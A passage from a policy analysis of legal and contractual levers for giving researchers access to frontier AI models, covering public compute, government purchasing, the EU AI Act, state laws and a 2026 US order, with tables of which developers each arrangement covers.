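Governments can attach conditions to things developers want, such as time on public supercomputers. They could require a company that uses one to let the shared project study the resulting model, including its checkpoints. This would suit research because the records would already be on public machines. But the largest developers have far more computing power than any government offers, so the condition would mainly affect universities, start-ups and some European companies. California's 2025 AI safety law set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could have this rule from the start.

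Government purchasing reaches more developers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A condition in such contracts would apply to xAI, which METR did not name among the participants in its industry report. The sums are small compared with the developers' revenue and investment, but government contracts also bring prestige and help developers win other business.

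The main drawback of making access a condition of government contracts is that officials buying software want to know whether that product is safe to use. They will probably ask for tests of the version on sale, not years of open-ended research on models the government will never buy. A legislature could set a broader condition for all large AI contracts, but it still wouldn't cover companies that sell nothing to the government. For the United States and its allies, that includes Chinese developers.

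### What the law requires

European law goes furthest in requiring access to models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other means, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds the access for outside evaluators described earlier.

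These powers are for checking whether a developer is managing its risks and obeying the law. They do not entitle scientists to study how deception develops during training. They also apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so they mostly do not cover a model that an American company uses only internally. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the relevant one here. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The Act itself still binds all these developers when they offer their models in Europe.

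The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give data to approved researchers who study systemic risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. If a platform objects that a request would endanger its security or trade secrets, it must propose another way to provide the information. A similar rule for AI could name the shared project as an approved researcher. Model weights are more valuable to thieves than most platform data, so the rule would have to let developers provide access on their own premises or through a secure interface.

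California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and describe their use of outside evaluators, though a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, which European rules cover less directly. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach, and neither law gives research institutions access to models.

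The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, an American legal publication, described the result as a licensing system in practice. The government can therefore make domestic developers cooperate, but it has used that power to control releases, and outside scientists gain nothing from tests whose results stay secret.

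| Lever | What it covers | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Research or testing, as the parties agree | Developers that do not sign |
| White House Accord | Outside audits | Non-signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers |
| Public computing | Research, if the conditions require it | Companies with enough chips of their own |
| Public purchasing | Usually tests of the product | Developers that do not sell to that government |
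| EU AI Act and code | Testing and enforcement | Most models that never reach the European market |
| California and New York laws | Disclosure | Outside researchers who need the model itself |
| US order of June 2026 | Government access before release | Internal-only models and independent researchers |

### Coverage by developer

No single arrangement covers every developer, and some developers are missed by more than one. The table shows three of the arrangements by developer. A blank in the METR column means only that METR did not name the company, which may have taken part and then withdrawn without an announcement.

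| Developer | METR's report of May 2026 | White House Accord | EU code in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Took part | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Took part | Signed | Refused |
| xAI, SpaceX's AI division | | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral | | Did not sign | Signed |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | | Did not sign | Not among the first signatories |

Meta's row shows that a company can refuse in one setting and agree in another. Meta rejected the European code but gave METR access to its most capable internal model under an agreement it could leave at any time. It may object more to permanent legal duties than to giving outsiders access, so a contract with strong confidentiality terms could be a better first step with Meta than a new law. SpaceX is harder to judge because it committed to hiring an auditor when it signed the Accord, but the value of that commitment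 will depend on the terms of the audit.

When a developer releases its model weights, outsiders can study them, but they still lack the training data, checkpoints and internal records, and they cannot see any stronger model the company has kept back. The project should ask these developers for records instead of weights. A developer could supply a set of checkpoints with each release at little extra risk, because it has already given up control of the final model.

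Most of these forms of pressure would not work on Chinese developers, and China's government would be unlikely to let an institution of American allies send assessors into their offices. It would be more realistic for Chinese assessors to do similar work there. Both sides could agree on what to measure, such as the share of internal AI agents that the company monitors, and publish results in the same form. They could build on existing methods, since the Shanghai AI Lab's already resemble Western ones. Neither side could fully check the other's figures, but both could easily see which developers published none.
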